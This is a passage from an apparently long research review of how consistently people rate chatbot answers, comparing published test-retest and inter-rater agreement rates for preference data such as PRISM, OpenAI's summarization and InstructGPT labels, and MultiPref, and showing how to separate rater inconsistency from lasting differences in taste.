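The researchers don't mention swapping the order of the answers, either. If both sessions used the same order, any habit of favoring one side of the screen would have raised the match rate. Memory may have raised it too, since three days is short and the questions were the participants' own. But some questions may have gone out of date by the second session, as with the presentation, which could have lowered the rate. The 68% figure is more likely to overstate than understate how often people would repeat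 a preference between two ordinary chatbot answers, though a sample of ten people is too small to show by how much.

A larger retest would not be expensive. To estimate a match rate of about 70% to within 5 points, researchers need about 320 independent comparisons, or more if each person contributes several. Participants in the memory study earned $14 an hour and gave around nine usable judgments in a session of about 30 minutes. At that rate, 320 repeats would cost about $240 in pay. That figure includes time spent building a memory profile, which a retest would not need.

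### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored the same answer, from the same model and to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. The gaps averaged 35 points, and the largest was 90.

Some of the ratings are hard to explain as considered opinions. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache at 89 one time and 15 another. When a chatbot malfunctioned and repeated the user's prompt word for word, one person gave the reply both a 47 and a 1. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs into four groups by likely cause and judged that in just over half,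 the person had no real preference to report.

These 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistent ratings and kept only those. Calculating a retest rate would also require the number of times someone rated an identical answer twice and gave similar scores.

The published counts leave that number almost completely open. The search began with 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had responded to very similar prompts. In 136 of them, the scores differed by 15 points or more. The researchers then narrowed these down:

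| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Similar prompts, scores at least 15 points apart | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Identical answers as well | 65 |
| Same model as well | 44 |

Ghafouri and colleagues did not apply the same steps to the 547 pairs with similar scores. If all 547 involved identical answers from the same model, then 44 of 591 such repeats were inconsistent, or 7%. If none did, then all 44 were inconsistent, or 100%. They acknowledge that their selection prevents them from estimating base rates.

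The 44 pairs are not independent, because three ratings of the same greeting can form three pairs (10 and 50, 50 and 100, 10 and 100). One person's erratic scores can therefore count several times.

The matching covered the prompt, the answer and the model, but not the earlier conversation or any other answers on the screen, so a person may have rated the same text in different situations. One person gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same polite reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." The lower score may have come at the end of a conversation in which the advice was worse. A rater might also mark an answer down because a better one appeared beside it. A planned retest avoids this problem by keeping everything on the screen the same.

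#### Why 19.9% and 56.4% can both be true

Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) were inconsistent, but that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. The figures differ because the overall rate counts every pair equally, while the median counts every annotator equally.

Suppose four people each judge 10 pairs twice and are each inconsistent on 6, while a fifth person judges 160 pairs twice and is inconsistent on 16. Together they are inconsistent on 40 of 200 pairs, or 20%. But four of the five people have an individual rate of 60%, so the median individual rate is 60%.

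Here, though, the two figures probably come from different sets of pairs. An appendix reports a much larger set of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. Of these, 24,138 (54.9%) were inconsistent, which is very close to the median of 56.4%. The appendix also notes that earlier drafts reported that only 26.55% of PRISM annotators had any inconsistent pairs. If that figure describes the smaller set, most annotators had no inconsistent pairs there, so the median rate would have been zero.

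The distinction matters because Ghafouri and colleagues take the median as evidence that inconsistency is routine for a typical annotator. The threshold applies to how similar the prompts are, so the two answers in a pair can differ, and a person who scores them differently may simply think one is better. Even in the smaller set, the answers differed in 70 of the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts.

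The larger set probably contains many more pairs of this kind. Its inconsistency rate hardly depends on how similar the prompts are, at 54.0% when they are only loosely similar and 54.8% when they are identical. If unstable opinions were the main cause, identical prompts should produce fewer inconsistent scores than loosely similar ones. Most of the gaps more likely reflect differences between the answers, so neither 19.9% nor 56.4% can be used as a retest rate.

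### Retests of related judgments

Retests of other kinds of rating give a rough sense of whether 68% is unusual. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, five experts scored a chemistry assistant's answers for completeness, relevance, clarity and whether the assistant had kept to its task. Five of the 35 questions were duplicates, and the experts gave these the same score 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Agreement between different experts was lower, with an average weighted kappa of 0.59.

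These experts had more help than people who state a preference, because they scored each answer on three-level scales with written definitions and could see notes on what a good answer should contain. The duplicates were in the same set of questions, and the researchers don't report how far apart they were, so the experts may have remembered some of their first scores. With only five repeated questions, one unusually easy or hard question could also shift the result noticeably.

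Abercrombie and colleagues ran a more demanding retest, with a two-week gap between rounds. US crowdworkers did four language tasks with 50 items each. They judged whether a post was offensive, whether a text was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from or contradicted another, and whether an expression such as "it" referred to anything. Thirty people began the first task, and 16 completed both rounds of all four.

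| Task | Options | Same person twice | Two different people | Same person, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 0.54 |
| Sentence meaning | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 0.59 |
| Reference | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 0.61 |

Overall, people repeated their own label 74.2% of the time. The last column roughly corrects for chance agreement by assuming that people used the options equally often. Offensive language has the second-highest raw match rate but the lowest corrected one, because it had only two options.

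The researchers deliberately chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so a random sample would probably have given higher figures. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison with the 68% from the memory study, and the interval around that figure easily includes 74%. Still, the 68% looks low by comparison, because the pairs in that study were screened for large differences and people judged them again after only three days. An earlier study of hate speech labels by some of the same researchers, over a similar gap and on the same recruitment platform, found a rate of 74.5%.

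The changed labels were spread fairly evenly across the 16 people. Individual match rates ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Each person repeated 200 labels, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points even if everyone were equally consistent. Removing the least consistent workers would have raised the average only slightly, because even the most consistent person changed nearly one label in five.

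## How often different people agree

When two people compare the same two language model answers and both pick a winner, they choose the same one about three times in four. Published rates for this range from about 63% to 82%. Much of the spread probably comes from who the raters were, how they were trained and how different the two answers were. Other agreement figures fall outside this range because they come from different tasks, such as choosing among four texts or giving a score on a scale.

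### Three OpenAI projects

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had workers from the labeling company Scale AI pick the best of four short texts written by a language model. The workers chose the most positive and happy continuation of a book passage in one task and the best summary of a Reddit post in another. They could not declare a tie. To measure agreement, the researchers sent 5% of the queries to five workers each, and two of the researchers answered a sample of 100 of these.

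Two workers picked the same continuation 38% of the time and the same summary 46% of the time. Random picks would match 25% of the time. Two researchers agreed on 62% of continuations and 61% of summaries.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how often a researcher agreed with a worker. The main text gives 38% for continuations and 46% for summaries. An appendix table lists those same figures as the agreement between two workers, and gives 44% and 38% for a researcher and a worker. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it lists all three comparisons side by side with a margin of error for each. The numbers in the main text were probably copied from the wrong row.

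If the appendix is right, the workers' disagreements had different causes in the two tasks. On continuations, researchers matched workers (44%) more often than workers matched each other (38%), as we would expect if the workers applied the researchers' standard with more random error. On summaries, researchers matched workers (38%) less often than workers matched each other (46%), which suggests that the workers shared a standard of their own. That standard may have been copying, since Ziegler and colleagues mention that some workers checked whether a summary copied text from the post as a quick test of its accuracy. The evidence is weak, though, because the 8-point gap is not much bigger than the margins of error (2 points on one figure and 5 on the other).

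These four-way rates are lower than later ones partly because people choosing among four options are less likely to match by chance. Corrected for chance, the researchers' 62% is a kappa of 0.49, which corresponds to a match rate of about 75% between two equally popular options. The workers' 38% and 46% correspond to about 59% and 64%. This conversion is rough because picking the best of four texts is a different task from comparing two.

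In its next project, OpenAI tried to bring its labelers' judgments closer to those of its researchers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that labelers in the previous project had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. This time, new labelers first worked through a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a chat room and get regular feedback. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later fired the lowest performers.

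The labelers compared two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The researchers calculated agreement only from which summary each person preferred, ignoring confidence and leaving out pairs on which either person was indifferent. Two labelers agreed 72% of the time in the training data and 73% of the time (±2 points) in the main evaluation.

In the paper's best-known figures, labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it could also be real if the trained labelers applied the criteria more consistently than the researchers did. Both figures come from pairs of summaries written by a single early model. The researchers chose these pairs because they had labeled more of them than any others. Across the whole training set, Stiennon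 and colleagues estimate that labelers agreed with researchers less often, 73 ± 3% of the time. Agreement also varied from about 65% to 85% with the skill of the labeler and the difficulty of the pair.

Raters had to agree with the researchers to keep the job, so these rates describe a selected and trained group. Ordinary readers with no instructions would probably agree with each other less often.

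The InstructGPT project of 2022 covered a much wider range of requests, from brainstorming to rewriting. Labelers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, whose labels were not used for training, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, even though only the first group had passed a screening test. If the margins are standard errors, the 4.7-point gap has a standard error of about 2 and is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the two groups compared different sets of answers, the whole gap could be explained by the second group's set being slightly easier to judge.

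### Raters compared with experts

Anthropic reported a lower rate than OpenAI in 2022, in the early work that its eight-point preference scale comes from. Its researchers agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 pairs. With that many independent pairs, the 95% interval is roughly 58% to 68%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The two companies had organized the work differently. Anthropic selected crowdworkers for how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, not for agreement with the researchers, and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The crowdworkers were not expected to check many facts, and they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. They also judged answers in conversations they had started themselves, whereas a researcher had to work out from the text what the crowdworker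 had wanted.

Some of the shortfall may come from the sample. Anthropic's reward model was also several points less accurate on these 320 pairs than on the full test set, and the researchers suspected the sample was poor. Anthropic had already dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker marked the weakest available preference, so very weak preferences among the crowdworkers don't explain the shortfall.

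In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), human annotators agreed with experts in the relevant field about 70% of the time. A group of language models doing the same job agreed with the experts about 64% of the time.

How often raters agree with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts agree on the same pairs. Experts disagree with each other too, so agreement of 63% or 70% doesn't mean that the raters were wrong on the remaining pairs. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs, so a rater who matched one of them 73% of the time would be doing as well as another researcher. If the researchers had agreed on 95% of pairs, the same rater would be doing much worse than another researcher.

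### Scales, ties and larger panels

For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), three people independently compared models' answers to about 4,000 prompts on a seven-point scale. Their agreement, measured with Gwet's AC2 (an agreement coefficient, not a match rate), ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which two models they were comparing. It was near the top of that range when one model was clearly better and near the bottom when the two were evenly matched, as with the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT. The Llama model won 36% of those comparisons and tied 31.5%.

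Pairs with a clear winner are easier to judge, which would explain this pattern. But AC2 may exaggerate the pattern because, like AC1, it can rise when one model wins most comparisons, even if raters agree no more often. *Llama 2* argues that low values are normal for a task as subjective as judging overall helpfulness.

Some of the highest recent match rates come from a 2025 Chinese-language preference dataset. Three doctoral students with research interests in computer science each judged the same 300 pairs of answers, choosing answer A, answer B or a tie. The three pairings of students matched on 76.7%, 78.7% and 80% of the answer pairs, which is high for a task with a tie option. The average corresponds to a kappa of about 0.68 if the students used all three options equally often, or about 0.57 if they almost never declared a tie.

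The choice of answers probably raised agreement. The developers had collected 65 answers to each prompt from models ranging from very small to very large, sorted them into five groups of similar answers, and kept one from each group. They also included an answer from GPT-4, then a leading model, for every prompt. A pair drawn from such a set will often contain one obviously weaker answer. The three students also had similar backgrounds, which may have given them similar expectations.

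*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) is at the other extreme. All five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa between two annotators was 0.33. The annotators saw a conversation and two possible next turns, one written by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They rated how similar the two turns were in content (on a five-point scale) and in style (on three levels), and marked whether the model's turn was reasonable at that point. They did not state which turn they preferred.

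The researchers first considered asking annotators which of two turns was more reasonable. In a paid pilot study, annotators struggled to rank two turns consistently when both made sense, so the researchers switched to a yes-or-no question. Pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers have the same problem when both answers are acceptable.

Five people will also all agree much less often than two will. If each person independently picks the favored answer with probability 0.8, any two of them match 68% of the time, but all five match only 33% of the time. Full agreement on only a quarter of items therefore doesn't mean that pairs of people rarely agree.

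People also agree moderately when they score single answers. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people scored interpretive answers from five language models for accuracy, nuance and coherence. The reliability of one person's scores, measured by ICC(3,1), ranged from 0.492 to 0.545 across the three criteria. ICC(3,1) is a version of the intraclass correlation that ignores differences in how strict raters are overall.

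We can translate this into a rough match rate. Suppose that two people's scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ, and that each person prefers whichever of two randomly chosen answers they scored higher. They will prefer the same answer with this probability:

probability of a match = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

With ρ between 0.492 and 0.545, the formula gives 66% to 68% agreement. This is only an approximation, because real scores on a five-point scale would often be tied, but it falls within the range found for direct comparisons.

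### The published rates side by side

The table includes two results from earlier sections, for the MT-Bench votes and for the annotators who compared search systems. The last column gives the coefficient from the original work if there is one, and otherwise a kappa that assumes raters used all the options equally often. The range for the Chinese dataset allows for ties being either rare or common.

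| Year | Source | Material | Who was compared | Options and ties | Match rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Continuations; summaries | Two workers | Best of four, no ties | 38%; 46% | 0.17; 0.28 |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Continuations; summaries | Researcher and worker | Best of four, no ties | 44%; 38% | 0.25; 0.17 |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Continuations; summaries | Two researchers | Best of four, no ties | 62%; 61% | 0.49; 0.48 |
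| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Two labelers | Two, indifference left out | 72–73% | 0.44–0.46 |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Researcher and labeler | Two, indifference left out | 73–77% | 0.46–0.54 |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Two researchers | Two, indifference left out | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Answers to varied requests | Two training labelers; two held-out labelers | Ranking, ties allowed | 72.6%; 77.3% | 0.45; 0.55 |
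| 2022 | Anthropic | Chatbot answers | Researcher and crowdworker | Two, weakest preferences left out | 63% | 0.26 |
| 2023 | MT-Bench | Chatbot answers | Two people, mostly graduate students | Two, ties left out | 81–82% | 0.62–0.64 |
| 2023 | MT-Bench | Chatbot answers | Two people, mostly graduate students | Two plus ties | 63–67% | 0.45–0.51 |
| 2023 | *Llama 2* | Chatbot answers | Three annotators | Seven-point scale | – | AC2 0.37–0.55 |
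| 2024 | Yan and colleagues | Preference data | Annotator and domain expert | – | About 70% | – |
| 2025 | Chinese-language dataset | Chatbot answers | Two doctoral students | Two plus ties | 77–80% | 0.53–0.70 |
| 2026 | Search study | Two search systems | Two annotators | Two | 72% | 0.42 |
| 2026 | *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* | Conversation turns | Two of five annotators | Scales of two to five points | – | Kappa 0.33 |
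| 2026 | *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | Interpretive answers | Individual raters | Five-point scale | – | ICC 0.49–0.55 |

### What range the figures support

The most comparable figures come from comparisons where two people judged the same two options and both chose a winner. Agreement ranges from 63% for Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers to 82% for the second turn of MT-Bench. Most figures are between 72% and 77%, including those for OpenAI's trained labelers and the 2026 search study. The InstructGPT figures are less comparable because labelers ranked several answers at once and could tie them.

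The lowest and highest agreement rates come from unusual conditions. Anthropic got the lowest rate by comparing people with different roles and little shared training. The highest, from MT-Bench, excludes ties and comes from comparisons of six models that differed widely in quality. Raters who share the same instructions and judge an ordinary mix of pairs will probably agree 72% to 77% of the time.

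If everyone had the same chance of picking the favored answer on every pair, a match rate of 73% would mean that chance was 84%. A match rate of 63% would mean a 76% chance, and a rate of 82% would mean 90%. In practice the chance varies from pair to pair, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

The rates do not show whether agreement has changed over the years. Labelers comparing summaries in 2020 agreed with each other about 72% of the time, as did annotators comparing search systems in 2026, but the tasks have little in common.

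Agreement between different people also looks high next to the 68% from the three-day retest, since people should in principle match themselves at least as often as they match others. However, the retest covered different material, and its margin of error easily includes rates in the high 70s. Researchers would have to measure both kinds of agreement on the same pairs to compare them properly.

Several figures in the table are not comparable with the 63% to 82% range. Chance agreement is lower for the four-way rates from 2019, and rates that include ties count a different set of outcomes. Coefficients such as AC2 and ICC are not percentages of matching choices. The 70% from Yan and colleagues describes consistency in scoring, which may not involve choosing between two answers.

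Figures for majority votes don't belong there either, because they are usually higher than figures for one rater. When Stiennon and colleagues combined three labelers' choices by majority vote, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

A one-sided majority can also hide a lot of disagreement. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), three people compared 90 pairs of research proposals written by four language models. Counting ties as half a win, the majority favored GPT-5.2 in 80.5% of its comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 77.5%, GLM-5 in 23.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 21.4%. If each model met the others equally often, the majority must have favored a proposal from the top two models over one from the bottom two about 92% of the time. Three people judging independently would produce that result if each favored the top models' proposals 83% of the time, but any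 two of them would agree on only 72% of those pairs.

### Why in-product ratings give no agreement rate

Measuring agreement requires at least two people to judge the same answers, and researchers usually have to plan and pay for this overlap. Stiennon and colleagues bought only one label for most comparisons so that they could cover more of them, but they drew 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool. Under the 2019 design, 50 of every 1,000 queries go to five people each. This requires 200 extra labels and yields 500 pairs of judgments, because five people form ten pairs per query.

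A company could collect millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its chatbot without two people ever rating the same answer. The model normally writes a new answer for each user, and only that user sees it and can rate it. Even two people who type the same question will usually get differently worded answers, perhaps at different points in different conversations.

The overall share of positive ratings doesn't show how often people agree, either. Suppose 80% of ratings are thumbs up. Everyone might like the same 80% of answers, in which case two people rating the same answer would always match. Or each person might press thumbs up 80% of the time regardless of the answer, in which case two people would match 68% of the time and kappa would be zero. If each answer has only one rating, the data would look the same in both cases.

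Rating is also optional. If people mostly rate answers that are unusually good or bad, their ratings will overrepresent answers that are easy to judge. Even if a company found answers that several users had rated, the level of agreement on those might not hold for the rest.

Public voting sites such as Arena have nearly the same problem, because usually only one visitor votes on each pair of answers. The site can still rank models, because a ranking combines votes on many different prompts. But to find out how well crowd votes match expert opinion, researchers have to ask experts to judge a sample of these pairs. They also need at least two experts per pair to find out how often experts agree with each other.

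Even then, they would be comparing the person who asked the question with people who only read it. An expert may be better at spotting a factual error, while the visitor knows what they wanted from the answer. Likewise, a company that sent saved chatbot answers to a panel of raters could measure how often the panel members agreed with each other and with the original user, but not how often two users with the same need would agree.

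## Why people disagree, and how much of it is stable

When two people pick different winners, they may want different things from an answer, read the instructions differently, or find the answers so close that either person could easily have picked the other one. Someone with a firm taste for short answers will probably make the same choice next week, but someone who found the answers nearly equal may not.

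### Close pairs and discussion

People disagree most when the two answers are almost equally good. Stiennon and colleagues report that OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries, where one model had written both (kappa 0.30). They agreed on about 80% of the easiest pairs, where one summary came from a model not yet trained on preference judgments and the other from the person who wrote the Reddit post (kappa 0.60).

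Raters can partly tell when two answers are close in quality. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset in which raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer. It sets aside one rater's judgment and keeps only pairs on which all the other raters chose the same answer. Across 57,566 judgments set aside this way, the rater left out agreed with the others about 4 percentage points more often when the others' preferences were strong than when they were weak. The difference is probably small because pairs on which the other raters all agree are mostly easy to judge already.

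In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice while reading disagreed with each other more often. Going back and forth is more likely a sign of indecision between two answers of similar quality than a cause of disagreement.

OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. If fixed differences in taste caused most of their disagreements, discussion should not have removed so many of them. Some researchers had probably missed a detail that a colleague pointed out. But others may have just given in to their colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues also don't say how they chose which comparisons to discuss.

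### Agreement within a group and between groups

Discussion can also produce agreement by creating rules specific to the group. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, split twelve researchers into six teams of two. Each team wrote guidelines for rating chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. In a procedure called LEAP, teammates rated a batch of 50 replies separately, compared their ratings in a recorded half-hour call, and then rated again. Two teams re-rated the same batch until their average kappa passed 0.7. The other four moved to a new batch after every call, and none of them passed 0.7.

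Teammates came to agree with each other more than with members of other teams. The recordings show that this was because teams used different criteria. One team scored information content by how specific a reply was, while another counted sentences and checked facts. Two teams judged humanlikeness without looking at the prompt, so a reply that copied the prompt word for word could score well with them, while two others marked such a reply down.

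Lee and colleagues then gave each team's guidelines to crowdworkers who had passed a test of how well they agreed with that team. The table shows the average kappa for the four teams that did not re-rate batches.

| Quality rated | Workers with the same guidelines | Workers with different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

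The gap is smallest for appropriateness, which every team understood as whether the reply made sense in context. For the two teams that had reached 0.7, the workers' kappa on humanlikeness was 0.19 and 0.30 among those using the same guidelines, and 0.09 between those using different guidelines. Since agreement was low even among workers with the same guidelines, the written rules preserved only part of the agreement that the researchers had reached by talking.

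OpenAI's trained labelers agreed with its researchers on up to 77% of pairs, but another company could train labelers to agree with its own researchers just as often using different rules. The two groups would then consistently disagree, even if their members had similar tastes before training.

### Different tastes and different readings of the prompt

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what raters disagree about in two datasets built largely from real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people gave each answer its own score from 1 to 5. The paper counts a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all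 MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other displays its command prompt | 20% | 22% |
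| Length | Whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | More and less technical accounts of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One answer rejects physical punishment of pets and the other suggests methods | 16% | 0% |
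| Capabilities | One answer calls a garbled sum impossible and the other tries to interpret it | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | An answer that names the wrong algorithm for a math problem | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. They attribute more than 75% of it to factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests. Three of the researchers independently sorted another 50 pairs from each dataset by cause of disagreement. Their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6, so identifying the causes is partly a matter of judgment.

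The categories describe how two answers differ, so they give only limited evidence about whether raters' preferences are stable. When one answer is longer, some raters may always prefer the shorter one, while others may have no settled view about length and choose differently each time. Both cases would count as disagreement about length.

The number of split votes also does not show that tastes differ. If each rater independently picks the same favored answer 84% of the time, two raters will agree at the usual rate of 73%, and four raters will split on about half of all pairs, even with no lasting differences between them. The taxonomy is strong evidence that raters had reasonable grounds to differ, but only repeated judgments could show how many would differ in the same way again.

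### The format of the task

People may also judge the same answers differently depending on how researchers ask. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in two formats. In one, students scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, picked the better one or neither, and marked how much better it was. Two students judged each pair in both formats, at different times and in different orders. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

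To compare the formats, the researchers converted each student's two scores into a preference for the higher-scoring answer, or into no preference if the scores were equal.

| Who and what | Match rate | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both scoring answers one at a time | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two students, both comparing pairs | 59% | 0.40 |
| The same student in the two formats | 60% | 0.50 |

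Agreement was similar in both formats, which counts against the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than scores. But the students disagreed on mostly different items in each. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students were at least three points apart. About 10% of items were ambiguous in the scoring task and 13% in the comparison task, and the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small language models that labeled the same data disagreed with each other on different items again, with an overlap below 0.07. The researchers conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the individual answers.

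The data don't fully support that conclusion. Two unrelated sets of this size would overlap by roughly 0.11, and the observed overlap is about twice that. With only two students scoring each item, one careless score can make an easy item look ambiguous or a hard one look clear, so the overlap would be low even if the same items were hard in both formats.

The 60% match between formats is also hard to interpret, because nobody repeated a task in the same format. Students might have changed many of their choices even if the format had stayed the same. Participants in the three-day retest repeated only 68% of their choices.

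### Separating inconsistency from lasting differences

If the same people judge the same pairs twice, researchers can split disagreement into two parts with a simple subtraction. Take one pair of answers, and let d₁ and d₂ be the leans of two people. The match rates from the first section are:

same person twice: (1 + d₁²)/2

two different people: (1 + d₁d₂)/2

Averaging the first formula over everyone gives a retest rate of (1 + mean of d²)/2. For two people drawn at random from a large group, the average of d₁d₂ is the square of the mean lean, so the inter-rater rate is (1 + (mean of d)²)/2. Subtracting one from the other gives:

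retest agreement − inter-rater agreement = (mean of d² − (mean of d)²)/2 = V/2

V is the variance in lean between people, which measures how much their lasting preferences differ. When there are many pairs of answers, V is the average of this variance across the pairs.

Suppose people match their own earlier choices 80% of the time and match each other 70% of the time. Two people then disagree on 30% of answer pairs. Self-inconsistency accounts for 20 of these 30 percentage points, because even two people with identical leans would disagree that often. Stable differences between people account for the other 10. The variance of leans between people, V, is 0.2, so the standard deviation is about 0.45, or about 22 percentage points in choice probability.

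By this formula, all 50 points of disagreement are stable in the first section's crowd of people like Ana and Ben, and none are stable in its crowd of coin-tossers.

This assumes that the two sessions are independent. If people remember their earlier choices and repeat them, the stable part looks too large. In the example, suppose people remembered and repeated 20% of their choices. They would have matched themselves on only 75% of the rest, and the stable part would fall from 10 points to 5. If people change their minds between sessions, the stable part looks too small.

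"Stable" here covers anything a person does consistently. That includes preferring short answers, but also never checking facts or misreading the instructions in a way that nobody corrected.

#### Why published figures cannot be subtracted

Subtracting a typical inter-rater agreement rate of 73% from the 68% test-retest rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives −5 points, but a variance can't be negative. The two rates come from different people judging different answers. Differences in difficulty alone changed agreement between OpenAI's researchers by 15 points, more than the entire stable part of the disagreement in the example.

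Even a study that measures both rates on the same pairs needs a lot of data. With 75 independent comparisons behind each rate, a 10-point difference between them has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points.

The data from the student experiment could give a better estimate of how much disagreement is stable than the published figures do. The 60% match rate measures how often the same student's judgments matched across the two formats. Researchers could also calculate how often two different students' judgments match when one scores answers and the other compares them. The change of format would affect both rates alike, so the gap between them would reflect lasting differences between students.

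#### Studies with both measurements

The two-week retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, described earlier, reports both rates for four language tasks. The subtraction also works for tasks with three options. If both rates describe the same people and items, they split as follows, in percentage points:

| Task | Disagreement between two people | Self-inconsistency | Stable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
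| Offensive language | 31.7 | 25.6 | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 36.4 | 30.8 | 5.6 |
| Sentence meaning | 41.4 | 27.4 | 14.0 |
| Reference | 23.8 | 19.5 | 4.3 |

Self-inconsistency makes up between 66% and 85% of the disagreement. The share is as high for offensive language, where one might expect people's values to matter, as for the grammatical question of what "it" refers to. But people were not judging chatbot answers, and the items were unusually contentious.

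Qiu and colleagues had eight annotators rate how similar two language model answers were, rather than which was better. In each round, every annotator saw three pairs a second time, with left and right swapped and at least 12 other items in between. All 24 repeats of each kind of rating were within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Two different annotators were within one point of each other 78% to 84% of the time.

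For numerical ratings, average squared differences split in the same way as match rates. For overall similarity, 8 of the 24 repeat ratings changed by one point, so the average squared change was 0.33. Different annotators were at least two points apart on 22% of ratings, so their average squared difference was at least 0.88. Annotators' inconsistency with themselves therefore accounted for at most 38% of the disagreement. It accounted for at most 39% for similarity of form and 28% for similarity of meaning.

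This is nearly the opposite of the result for the four language tasks. The difference may be partly because the annotators repeated their ratings within one sitting and could have remembered some of them. On a numerical scale, people also count as disagreeing if one is consistently stricter than the other, even if they rank everything in the same order. The sample is also very small, with only 24 repeats.

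In a larger study of robot behavior, *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) had ten people choose what a robot should do in each of 1,800 scenes, and repeated 20 scenes without telling them. The benchmark gives more weight to people who were more consistent on the repeats. The same design would work for chatbot answers, but the choice of people would matter. From twenty volunteers, the researchers picked the ten whose questionnaire answers differed most, which probably made the lasting differences between participants larger than in an ordinary group.

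*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) offers indirect evidence that some differences between raters last. A language model was given examples of one person's ratings and then predicted new ones. With eight examples, it predicted helpfulness ratings with 52.5% accuracy when the examples came from the same person as the new ratings, and 48.3% when they came from someone else. For harmlessness, the figures were 50.1% and 46.0%. The gains are modest, and some may reflect how people use the scale rather than what they value. In a related test on harmlessness, always guessing a person's most common label was slightly more accurate than the model (50.2% against 49.0%).

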